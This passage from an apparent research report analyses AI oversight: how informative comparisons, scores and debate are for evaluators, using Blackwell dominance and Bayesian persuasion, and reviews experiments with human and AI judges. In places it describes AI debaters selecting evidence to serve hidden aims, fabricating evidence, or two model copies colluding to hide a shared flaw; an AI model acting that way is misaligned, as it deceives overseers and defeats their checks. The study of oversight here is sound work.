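(The last two tasks have no correct answers, so the error is the rate at which workers disagreed.)

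Direct comparisons had lower error in six of the seven tasks and were always faster. If workers had compared items by scoring them first, the errors should have been about the same.

Suppose, as a simplification, that all pairs of circles are equally hard, score noise is normal, and each circle is equally likely to be the larger. By the ROC test, the scores then dominate the choice exactly when ordering the scores is at least as accurate as choosing directly. Ordering is right 83% of the time and choosing 94%, so the scores don't dominate the choice. The choice doesn't dominate the scores either. It multiplies the odds that the chosen circle is larger by about 16, and two scores that are far enough apart give stronger evidence than that. For about 31% of pairs, the scores give this stronger evidence and favor the circle that is in fact larger. An overseer who needed odds of 20 to 1 before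 acting could therefore act on some pairs of scores but never on a single comparison.

With large samples, the choice between comparisons and scores doesn't depend on the number of items or measurements. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a given number of items, the squared error in the estimated rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n measurements of either kind. Comparisons are better if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores, but the proof doesn't give the exact threshold. The choice also depends on whether the developer wants to estimate the rewards themselves or their ranking. With five workers per method, the spelling task gave nearly equal squared errors (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores), but the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.277 for comparisons and 0.129 for scores.

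Evidence from professional work is similar. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality. They had 51 lawyers either score the documents with expert rubrics or compare them in pairs. The lawyers preferred the document from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put the pair in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

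Length explains much of this advantage. The better documents were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer in 300 matched pairs, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. That leaves roughly 6 points above chance, compared with 4 for the rubrics, whose scores may also partly reflect length. Longer legal work may be better because it covers more, so removing the whole effect of length could overcorrect. The rubrics may also have measured qualities other than the ones the researchers varied.

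Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence, since they can agree on something irrelevant. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of judgements about images, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.373 for direct preferences and 0.306 for preferences derived from ratings.

When the evaluator is a language model, comparisons may be easier to distort than scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses that a model judge had rejected, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but 9% of the preferences implied by scores. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, their scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while the same judges declared ties in 2% to 7% of comparisons.

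A low rate of reversals doesn't prove that scores are more informative, because a judge who gave every response a 5 would never reverse a preference and would give the developer no information. Yang and colleagues found that comparisons recovered the intended order better than rubrics for all eight judge models they tested. The two results are compatible if comparisons are more sensitive to every difference between two outputs, including irrelevant ones. In that case, a developer should worry more about comparisons when a model has an incentive to add irrelevant differences, as it does during training.

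### Raters with different scales

Scores from different people may also not be comparable. One reviewer may score every item between 0.6 and 1, and another may never go above 0.4. If each scores one item, the higher score may reflect only who gave it. The two scores then can't reproduce the choice of a single person who sees both items, so the argument for dominance fails even if nobody makes random errors.

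Many researchers have concluded that only the ranking within each reviewer's scores is useful. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove otherwise. They assign two items at random to two reviewers, whose scales can be any increasing functions of the true value. Each reviewer ranks only one item, so the rankings contain no information and an estimator that uses them can only guess. Always picking the item with the higher score is no better than guessing for some pairs of scales. But picking it with probability

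(1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|))/2,

where y₁ and y₂ are the scores and w is any strictly increasing function from 0 towards 1, is right more than half the time for every pair of scales.

Suppose the true values are 0.8 and 0.3, the lenient reviewer reports 0.6 + 0.4v for an item of value v, and the strict one reports 0.4v. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.92 and 0.12, a gap of 0.80 in the right direction. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.32 and 0.72, a gap of 0.40 in the wrong direction. The gap in the right direction is always larger, because each reviewer gives the better item a higher score than they would give the worse one, so trusting large gaps more than small ones helps on average. With w(x) = x/(1 + x), the estimator is right 54% of the time.

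This is a small gain, and one person who compared both items without error would always be right. But the scores contain information about how much the items differ, and this person's choice does not. So when the size of the difference matters, neither source dominates the other.

### What unlimited data leave undetermined

Some questions about the reward function can't be answered with data from a given source, however much the developer collects. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) ranks sources of data by which questions they leave unanswered. It models a source as a function f that maps each reward function R to the data f(R) that R would produce. If the data are random, f(R) is their probability distribution, which an overseer with unlimited data would learn exactly.

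Reward functions with the same f(R) are indistinguishable using source f alone. Grouping them together gives f's invariance partition. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Each of f's groups then lies inside one of g's, which means that f's partition refines g's.

This order is Blackwell dominance between experiments whose signal is f(R). The link is new to this report but follows directly from the definitions. If f's partition refines g's, anyone who knows f(R) can work out g(R), which is a garbling without randomness. If it doesn't, some pair of reward functions gives the same signal under f but different signals under g, and no garbling of f(R) can separate them. As with Blackwell's order, some pairs of sources are incomparable. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less of the reward function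 undetermined than either one alone.

They apply the order to an agent that moves between situations and gets a reward at each step. An evaluator judges a stretch of behaviour by its return, the sum of its rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Potential shaping is a change to the rewards that is often undetectable. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the return of a complete run, these additions cancel except for the term for the starting situation.

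| Unlimited data from | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting situation, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of any stretches | Rewards for impossible steps and the overall scale; in some environments, everything but the order of the rewards and which are zero |
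| The policy of a noisy demonstrator, who takes better actions more often | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| The policy of an optimal demonstrator | Everything but which actions are best in each situation |

The noise in the first two rows follows the Bradley–Terry curve applied to returns. Noisy comparisons of stretches therefore rank above noiseless ones.

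Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the developer will use the reward function. Most sources are sufficient for finding the best policy in the same environment, but noiseless comparisons may not be. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and X, where X is either 1.5 or 3. A noiseless evaluator ranks X above 1 and 1 above 0 in both cases. But the gamble is worth 0.75 on average in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the best action differs. A Bradley–Terry evaluator would prefer X to 1 in 62% of comparisons if X is 1.5 and in 88% if it is 3, so enough comparisons would reveal which value is correct. An optimal demonstrator would reveal the best action immediately, but one who took the sure reward wouldn't reveal whether X was greater than 1. Noiseless comparisons would reveal that, so they and optimal demonstrations are incomparable in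 this task.

The results for noisy data assume that the overseer knows how noisy the evaluator is. Otherwise, the scale of the rewards would be undetermined too, because doubling all the rewards while halving the evaluator's sensitivity to them would leave every choice probability the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward function becomes wrong.

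### When noise helps

An evaluator who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't, and we can see why with a single pair of outputs.

| First output's lead | Noiseless evaluator picks it | Bradley–Terry evaluator picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 52.5% |
| −0.1 | 0% | 47.5% |

Neither the noiseless evaluator nor the Bradley–Terry evaluator is more informative than the other in Blackwell's order. Suppose the developer knows that the first output is better and wants to know whether it is better by 0.1 or by 3, which are equally likely. The noiseless evaluator picks the first output in both cases, so the developer can do no better than chance. One choice from the Bradley–Terry evaluator lets the developer guess correctly 71% of the time. If the developer instead wants to know whether the lead is 0.1 or −0.1, again equally likely, the noiseless evaluator's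 choice shows which with certainty, while one Bradley–Terry choice gives the right answer only 52.5% of the time.

More noisy choices help, but with leads this small the developer would need about 1,100 independent choices to be 95% accurate. No finite number of noisy choices gives certainty, so none dominates a noiseless comparison. They approximate it more closely as their number grows, and the order of Skalse and colleagues describes the limit.

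Noise helps here because it is added before the comparison. The Bradley–Terry evaluator adds a random error to the difference in reward and reports the sign of the total, so the error is less likely to reverse a large difference. Noise added after the comparison is an ordinary garbling. If someone misrecorded 10% of the noiseless evaluator's choices, the first output would win 90% of the time whether it led by 0.1 or by 3. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction for training. Flipping labels at a fixed rate weakens all comparisons equally, while noise that depends on the difference leaves comparisons with large differences at almost full weight.

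The benefit may not appear with limited data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The reward models still improved with size roughly as predicted, but the fit was slightly worse. The theory also requires more comparisons when labels are noisy.

### Can choices reveal how strong a preference is?

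A developer can infer the size of a difference from choice frequencies only by knowing how the frequencies depend on it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that people's attention varies too much for developers to know this. In Xing's model, an evaluator's choice depends on the difference in reward multiplied by attention. A lead of 3 that gets one thirtieth of the usual attention leads evaluators to choose the better output 52.5% of the time, the same as a lead of 0.1 that gets the usual attention. An even split may mean that two outputs are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw few people notice. Xing proves that no number of choices alone can separate the two explanations.

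Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Evaluators prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, because B's large lead over C outweighs A's small lead over B.

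Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds must sum to zero around any loop of models, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. The part of the data that broke this rule was 4.2%, against 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). But Bradley–Terry lost only about 0.001 bits per vote after a correction for sampling error. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce this pattern, so the votes are weak evidence about attention.

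Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a different objection, that how often people prefer one response to another doesn't measure how much better it is. People would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, even though the second difference matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair of responses, so the frequency for an individual pair can't be observed.

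Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the developer's preferred model from such data. They imagine two models, each better than the other on one prompt. Two developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt, but disagree about which prompt matters more, would supply identical comparisons and want different models. The proof assumes noiseless comparisons, so it would not apply to unlimited choices that followed the Bradley–Terry curve with the developer's own rewards. However, the spelling example is a reason to doubt that real choices follow the curve with those rewards.

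Whitfill and Slocum instead ask labellers how much money an improvement is worth. If people would choose whichever response they value more, the amount determines the choice and so dominates it. They collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, and labellers reported that each one took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, though that test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of data. In a more direct test, labellers judged which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts identified the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

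## Does adding an opposing debater make the evidence more informative?

Inclusion does not rank debate against consultancy, because the debaters choose what the judge sees. A debate's table of signal probabilities is therefore the outcome of a game, and it can change whenever the players, their rewards or the judge's standards change. Economists call the study of such games Bayesian persuasion. The theorems below come from their papers, and the calculations with oversight examples are new unless a source is named.

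### One advocate

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The same numbers apply to an advocate who gains whenever a judge accepts an answer, whether or not it is right. The answer is right with probability 0.3. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the judge, so the judge accepts when the answer is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Before anyone knows the result, the advocate chooses an investigation (which tests to run, which experts to ask) and must then report the full outcome honestly.

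With no investigation, the judge rejects everything. With a conclusive one, the judge accepts 30% of answers. The advocate's best choice lies in between:

| State | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 | 0 |
| Answer is wrong | 3/7 | 4/7 |

An answer gets a favourable report with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the answers with favourable reports are right, which is just enough for the judge to accept them. The judge therefore accepts 60% of answers, despite knowing exactly how the advocate designed the investigation.

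No investigation can do better for the advocate than a 60% acceptance rate. The judge's beliefs after the report must average out to the prior of 0.3. The judge accepts an answer only with a belief of at least 0.5, and no belief is below 0, so the share of accepted answers times 0.5 can't exceed 0.3.

This evidence doesn't help the judge, who errs on 30% of answers with it and would err on 30% by rejecting every answer. It can help someone with different priorities, because an unfavourable report proves that the answer is wrong. Someone who assigns a loss of 2 to a false rejection and 1 to a false acceptance would have an expected loss of 0.60 without the report and 0.30 with it.

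The advocate's table also depends on the prior. If a share p of answers is right, and p is below one half, the advocate persuades the judge to accept a share p/(1 − p) of the wrong answers. That is 11% when one answer in ten is right, 43% when three in ten are, and all of them when half are. So the evidence becomes less informative as the model that writes the answers becomes more accurate. Blackwell's theorem compares fixed tables, but consultancy with a strategic advocate has a different table for each prior and standard of acceptance.

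A stricter judge gets better evidence. If the judge accepts an answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, the advocate can get only 10.7% of wrong answers accepted. An overseer who considers wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer equally bad would cut the error rate from 30% to 7.5% by committing to this stricter standard in advance. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies the similar problem of finding a good rule for declaring the winner between two debaters whose available arguments depend on the truth.

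In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (2021, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*) found that people behave much as the model predicts. Support for the model was strong with one sender, who used a noisy signal that the receiver then followed. Two competing senders who took turns revealed more in total than a single sender did.

### Two opposed advocates

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney to the courtroom. In AI oversight, the equivalent is a critic who gains whenever the judge rejects the answer. Each side can choose any investigation at no cost, and can make it depend on the other side's results. Either side can add to the evidence but not remove any of it.

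In the example with a 30% prior, the judge now learns the truth. Suppose the evidence so far leaves the judge with a belief b strictly between 0 and 1.

- If b is at least 0.5, the judge is going to accept. The critic does better to reveal the truth, because the judge will then reject with probability 1 − b.
- If b is below 0.5, the judge is going to reject. The advocate does better to reveal the truth, because the judge will then accept with probability b.

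As long as the judge is uncertain, one side wants to reveal more, so full disclosure is the only equilibrium. (Gentzkow and Kamenica consider only equilibria in which neither side randomises.) The resulting experiment Blackwell-dominates every other, including the one the advocate would have chosen alone.

The argument depends on how the debaters are rewarded. If a developer rewards each debater in proportion to the probability the judge assigns to its side, new evidence doesn't change either debater's expected reward, because the judge's beliefs must average out to the prior. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that every outcome is then an equilibrium, including one where both debaters stay silent. Rewarding debaters according to the verdict instead restores their incentive to disclose evidence.

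It also matters whether the debaters share any interests. In another of their examples, both attorneys want to keep terrorists from learning whether the CIA obtained a confession through torture. When they give this shared concern a weight of 16, the judge's belief that the confession was legal can settle anywhere from 0 to 0.25 or from 0.75 to 1. With a prior of 0.3, one equilibrium leaves the judge with a belief of either 0.25 or 0.75. The judge then convicts 10% of the time, and a quarter of those convictions are mistaken. This is still more informative than what the prosecutor would reveal alone, which leaves the judge with a belief of either 0.25 or 0.5. Two copies of one AI model could also share an interest, such as hiding a flaw they both have.

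Two senders may not disclose everything if each can discuss only its own proposal. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender discloses information about the quality of its own offering. Senders reveal more as their number grows, but they disclose fully only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

### When competition can reveal less

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition between senders can make the evidence more or less informative. It compares equilibria with collusive outcomes, which the senders could not change to benefit one of them without harming another. An information environment is Blackwell-connected if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can alone produce any feasible outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal. This condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that,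 whatever the senders' preferences, no equilibrium is less informative than a collusive outcome.

The reason is that if a collusive outcome were more informative than an equilibrium and some debater preferred it, that debater could switch to it alone, so the supposed equilibrium would not be stable. The comparison is most useful for debaters with partly shared interests, because every outcome counts as collusive when their interests are exactly opposed.

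The condition fails when a debater can't reveal enough alone. For example, suppose an answer is right only if two facts agree. Each debater can reveal one of the facts, and neither fact is informative without the other. If both debaters stay silent, neither can change the judge's mind by speaking, so silence is an equilibrium even if both would gain from revealing both facts.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also warn that two outcomes may be incomparable, so an outcome that is no less informative than another is not necessarily more informative. In their example, the receiver faces an important question, worth 1, and a trivial one, worth 0.01. A noncommittal choice on the trivial question earns two thirds of its value. The two senders gain only if the receiver gets the important question right and stays noncommittal on the trivial one.

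If the senders collude, they answer the important question and leave the trivial one open, and the receiver's payoff is about 1.007. When they compete, one equilibrium has both answering only the trivial question, which gives the receiver 0.51. Neither sender can withdraw what the other has revealed, so neither can gain by answering the important question as well. Competition roughly halves the receiver's payoff in this equilibrium, but this doesn't violate the theorem because neither outcome includes all the information revealed in the other.

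### Speaking in turn

AI debaters often speak one after another, which Li and Norman (2019), in *Sequential Persuasion*, show can matter a great deal. One of their examples fits a judge who rejects an answer if the chance that it is right is below one third, sends it for review if the chance is between one and two thirds, and accepts it above that. The first sender likes review best and rejection least. The second likes acceptance best and review least. If 80% of answers are right, the results are:

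| Who speaks | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| First sender alone | Reviews 60% of answers and accepts 40% |
| First sender, then second | Accepts everything, as with no evidence |
| Second sender, then first | Learns the truth about every answer |

Adding the second sender at the end makes the evidence less informative. Whenever the first sender's evidence would lead to a review, the second sender would add evidence that leads to acceptance or rejection instead. The first sender dislikes rejection most, so it prefers not to influence the judge's decision.

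Li and Norman prove that adding a sender who speaks before everyone else never makes the equilibrium less informative, but adding one at any later point can make it less informative under some preferences. Speaking in turn is never more informative than speaking at once if no sender randomises. Extra rebuttals are mostly useless in their model because a sender can put everything into its last turn, though the sender who opens may benefit from a second turn.

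In the 30% example, it doesn't matter whether the advocate or the critic goes first. Li and Norman show that full disclosure follows in any order if, at each uncertain belief where the judge is indifferent between actions, some sender would rather reveal the truth. The only such belief in this example is 0.5, where the judge still accepts and the critic would rather reveal the truth.

### What if debaters can lie?

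These models make assumptions that favor the judge. The senders start with no private knowledge and can produce any evidence without effort or expense. The judge is a perfect Bayesian who can process unlimited material, so a sender can't hide an important fact among irrelevant ones. Gentzkow and Kamenica say that their main results need these assumptions. They do allow senders to keep results private and disclose only some, as long as each sender could prove its result if it wanted to. Fabricated evidence, which a language model can easily produce, is therefore a bigger problem for the theory than withheld evidence.

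At the other extreme, suppose debaters can say anything and the judge can check nothing. The judge's probability of accepting an answer then depends only on the transcript, so debaters with opposite rewards face the same zero-sum game whether the answer is right or wrong. By the minimax theorem, that game has a single value, so optimal debaters get right and wrong answers accepted equally often and the verdict carries no information. The verdict can be useful only if the game changes with whether the answer is right, for example because the judge can check a claim or because true positions are easier to argue for.

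There is some evidence that AI models find it easier to argue for positions they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what models believed before assigning them positions. The models persuaded judges more often when they defended what they believed, but pairwise comparisons tended to rate their arguments against their own beliefs as higher in quality.

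*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models cases between honest reporting and free invention. The sender commits to an official report, but the commitment holds only with some probability. When it fails, the sender can send any message it likes. If the commitment holds at least four sevenths of the time, the advocate with a 30% prior can still get 60% of answers accepted by making the official report accurate enough to offset the lies. Below four sevenths, the judge rejects every answer.

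### Debates with a limited number of arguments

Kovařík and Carey keep debaters honest but limit how much they can say. In their "feature debate", the world is a list of features and the question is about a function of them. Both debaters know all the features. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, then reveals the true value of one feature per turn for N turns. The judge updates by Bayes' rule, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

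If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. This is the same power that forces disclosure in the persuasion models. With just one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible in the worst case, and one half on average. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- **Unfair questions.** A ten-step proof is correct only if every step is. If each step is valid with probability one half and each debater has eight turns, the honest debater can establish eight steps. The judge's belief in a correct proof then reaches only 1/4, since the opponent simply avoids mentioning the other two.
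- **Unstable questions.** When the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of features are present, one missing feature can reverse it. The judge may stay at 50% throughout, or swing from near-certainty on one side to near-certainty on the other after each speech.
- **Distracting evidence.** A dishonest debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater must spend a turn, or several, explaining it away.

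Even straightforward evidence can mislead a judge who hears only part of it. When pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, their effects on the odds multiply, and each debater does best by presenting its strongest pieces. Suppose ten facts each double the odds that an answer is right, and three others each divide them by four. Starting from even odds, all thirteen facts give odds of 16 to 1 in favour. If each debater presents one fact per turn, then after three turns each the judge has heard three of the supporting facts and all three opposing ones, and the odds are 8 to 1 against. The supporting side would need seven turns to bring the odds above even.

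A judge who knew how the debaters chose their evidence could allow for the facts they left out. The judge in feature debate doesn't do this, and treats each argument as if it had come up by chance. In the persuasion models, the judge fully understands the senders' strategies. Human judges are probably somewhere in between.

Kovařík and Carey also consider judges who can take in only one binary digit of a feature at a time. The result is more encouraging if some features matter much more than others. When each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, the error after each debater has taken N turns is at most proportional to 1/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. The bound falls to an eighth of its starting value after nine turns each and to a sixteenth after sixteen, so the judge can get close to the truth long before learning every detail.

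Overseers can check how large a debate's error might be by reversing the speaking order. In feature debate, going second is never a disadvantage, and a large advantage means that the error may be large too. The worst-case error is at least half the gap between the beliefs that the two orders produce. The 2025 study of models' beliefs found that speaking second helped AI debaters. In their later experiments, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round's speeches simultaneously to avoid this advantage.

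### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a biased impression. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true arguments may win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them to serve another aim. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge was never asked to assess.

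Holland and colleagues prove in a formal model that a debater can pursue an aim other than winning with little effect on its chance of winning. Stricter cross-examination reduces this freedom but gives the judge more work. They report no experiments with real debaters.

In Blackwell's terms, the verdict experiment stays almost the same while the transcript experiment changes. A table with the states "safe" and "unsafe" can't show this difference. The difference matters to a developer who keeps transcripts for audits or other decisions, or whose judges later act on what they read.

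### What experiments have found

The early results, which Carro and colleagues summarise, depended on whether the judge could see the same evidence as the debaters. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors in those consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in a similar setting, and that optimising the debaters to be persuasive helped further. Debate helped less reliably when the judge could see everything the debaters could, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2024) and by Elasky and colleagues described earlier.

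Carro and colleagues withheld no information from the judges, who were less expert than the debaters. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each of 507 people chose a statement, took part in one of five versions of the experiment, and chose again. The consultant argued for the true statement in one run and the false one in another.

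| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion among human judges | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

People's beliefs clearly improved on their starting point after debate, but not after consultancy. The discussions that followed debate in the last two versions added almost nothing. Combining individual judgements worked better than discussion. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028).

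The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than the two separate results suggest. The percentages imply about 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

Neither persuasion model predicts the size of these effects well. Under full disclosure, the debate judges would have been right every time, but they were right 58% of the time. A strategic advocate facing a judge who starts at even odds would reveal nothing, so accuracy under consultancy should be 50%. The observed 49% is close to that, but judges would have scored about the same if they had ignored the consultant.

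### Why higher accuracy does not establish dominance

As with protocols A and C, the more accurate protocol may not dominate. If debate judges were right 57.6% of the time about both true and false statements, each verdict would shift the odds by a factor of 1.36. The consultancy judges could have reached 48.8% accuracy by accepting 5% of the consultant's right answers and 7.5% of its wrong ones. An acceptance would then divide the odds that the answer is right by 1.5. This is stronger evidence than any debate verdict, so debate would not dominate consultancy in this case, which the reported accuracies don't rule out.

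They also leave out confidence. Across the debate and deliberation groups, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were correct. Among the 27.6% of judgements made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 75% were correct, which leaves about 56% for the rest. The odds that a verdict is correct are therefore 3 to 1 for the confident verdicts and less than 1.3 to 1 for the others. An overseer who needs odds of 2 to 1 before acting could use the confident verdicts, but couldn't act on any verdict if the protocol recorded only the choice. Consultancy raised judges' confidence without making them more accurate, so the same cut-off might be useless there.

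In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, researchers instructed the model to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Overall accuracy was similar, at 51% with debate and 48% with consultancy, but with debate it depended more on the judge's assigned belief. Judges with true beliefs were 93% accurate with debate and 75% with consultancy, while those with false beliefs were 8% and 21% accurate. Someone who knew which judges had false beliefs could reverse their verdicts and be right about 93% of the time with debate and 77% with consultancy. A real overseer wouldn't know which judges had false beliefs, and most of the information was already in the assigned beliefs before the debate began.

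### When the judge is a model

Without assigned beliefs, results for AI judges varied widely:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

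Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Most of the facts were probably already in these models' training data, so the models had little to gain and could still switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. The smallest models may also have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

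When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Mixing different models and personas reversed the pattern, with minority judges giving up correct answers 18.7% of the time and wrong ones 25.8%. Debaters in all these experiments defended assigned statements, so the results describe typical disputes, not the claims a model would choose to exploit a judge's weak spots.

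Adding an opponent may even be the wrong choice when the judge is too weak to follow the arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two AIs first try to settle their differences. Debate always presents the judge with two conflicting answers, and a judge with no ability to solve the task can only pick one at random. The paper proves that such a judge is more accurate under the cooperative protocol if both AIs are reasonably calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. An overseer who suspects that the AIs might mislead it can't assume that they are calibrated.

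## Can more information make an evaluator's judgements worse?

Some AI judges were less accurate after reading a debate than before it. On average, this doesn't happen to a judge who updates by Bayes' rule and takes the best action for the resulting belief, because such a judge gives repetitive or misleading evidence only the weight it deserves. Blackwell's theorem is about such judges. If a judge misreads evidence, a transcript can contain everything in another and still lead to worse verdicts. The general theorems below are published results, and the worked numbers are new unless a source is named.

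### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a judge gains 1 by accepting a right answer, loses 3 by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 by rejecting. Accepting is worthwhile only if the answer is at least 75% likely to be right. Half of all answers are right, and a critic's report is correct 70% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. After one favourable report, the judge believes the answer is 70% likely to be right and so rejects it. The judge also rejects after an unfavourable report, so the average payoff is 0.

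Now the protocol shows the judge the same report twice, perhaps because a second copy of the critic repeats it in different words. The judge mistakes the two reports for independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 7/3 twice, to 49/9. The judge's belief rises to about 84%, so the judge accepts. But the answer is still 70% likely to be right, so each acceptance has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. Half of all reports are favourable, so the judge loses 0.1 per answer on average.

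Two identical reports are exactly as informative as one. If the second report is sometimes a fresh judgement, the pair is strictly more informative than the first report alone, but it can still do harm:

| Second report | True chance that the answer is right after two favourable reports | Judge's belief | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a copy | 70% | 84% | −0.10 |
| A copy 80% of the time | 72% | 84% | −0.06 |
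| Always independent | 84% | 84% | +0.11 |

The judge does worse with two reports than with one whenever the second is a copy more than about 52% of the time.

### Which ways of updating make information safe?

The double-counting judge overreacts, meaning that its belief moves further from the prior than Bayes' rule allows. Economists often model such errors with Grether's rule, which at an even prior turns the correct belief x into

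x^β / (x^β + (1 − x)^β).

An evaluator overreacts when the exponent β is above 1 and underreacts when it is below 1. With β = 2, a correct belief of 70% becomes 84%, as in the example.

*The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that overreaction is much more dangerous than underreaction. In its model, an adversary offers an agent a decision, knowing how the agent updates but not which signal it has seen. If the agent overreacts to even one signal, the adversary can make the agent's expected loss arbitrarily large. With the double-counting judge, the adversary only has to raise the stakes. If accepting a right answer gains 1,000 and accepting a wrong one loses 3,000, the judge loses 100 per answer on average. An agent that always underreacts can't be exploited this way, because any action that hurts it after one signal helps it at least as much after others.

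Underreaction doesn't protect a judge against every kind of manipulation, because the adversary in this result chooses the stakes, whereas an AI debater mostly chooses the evidence. People tend to underreact when they know the prior and the accuracy of the signal, but complexity seems to push them towards overreaction. A long debate transcript is closer to the complex case.

Underreaction also guarantees only that some information is no worse than none. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which more information is still worse than less. In oversight terms, a judge gains 20 by accepting a right answer and loses 30 by accepting a wrong one, so it should accept if the answer is at least 60% likely to be right. The prior is 50%, and the judge moves only halfway from the prior to the correct belief.

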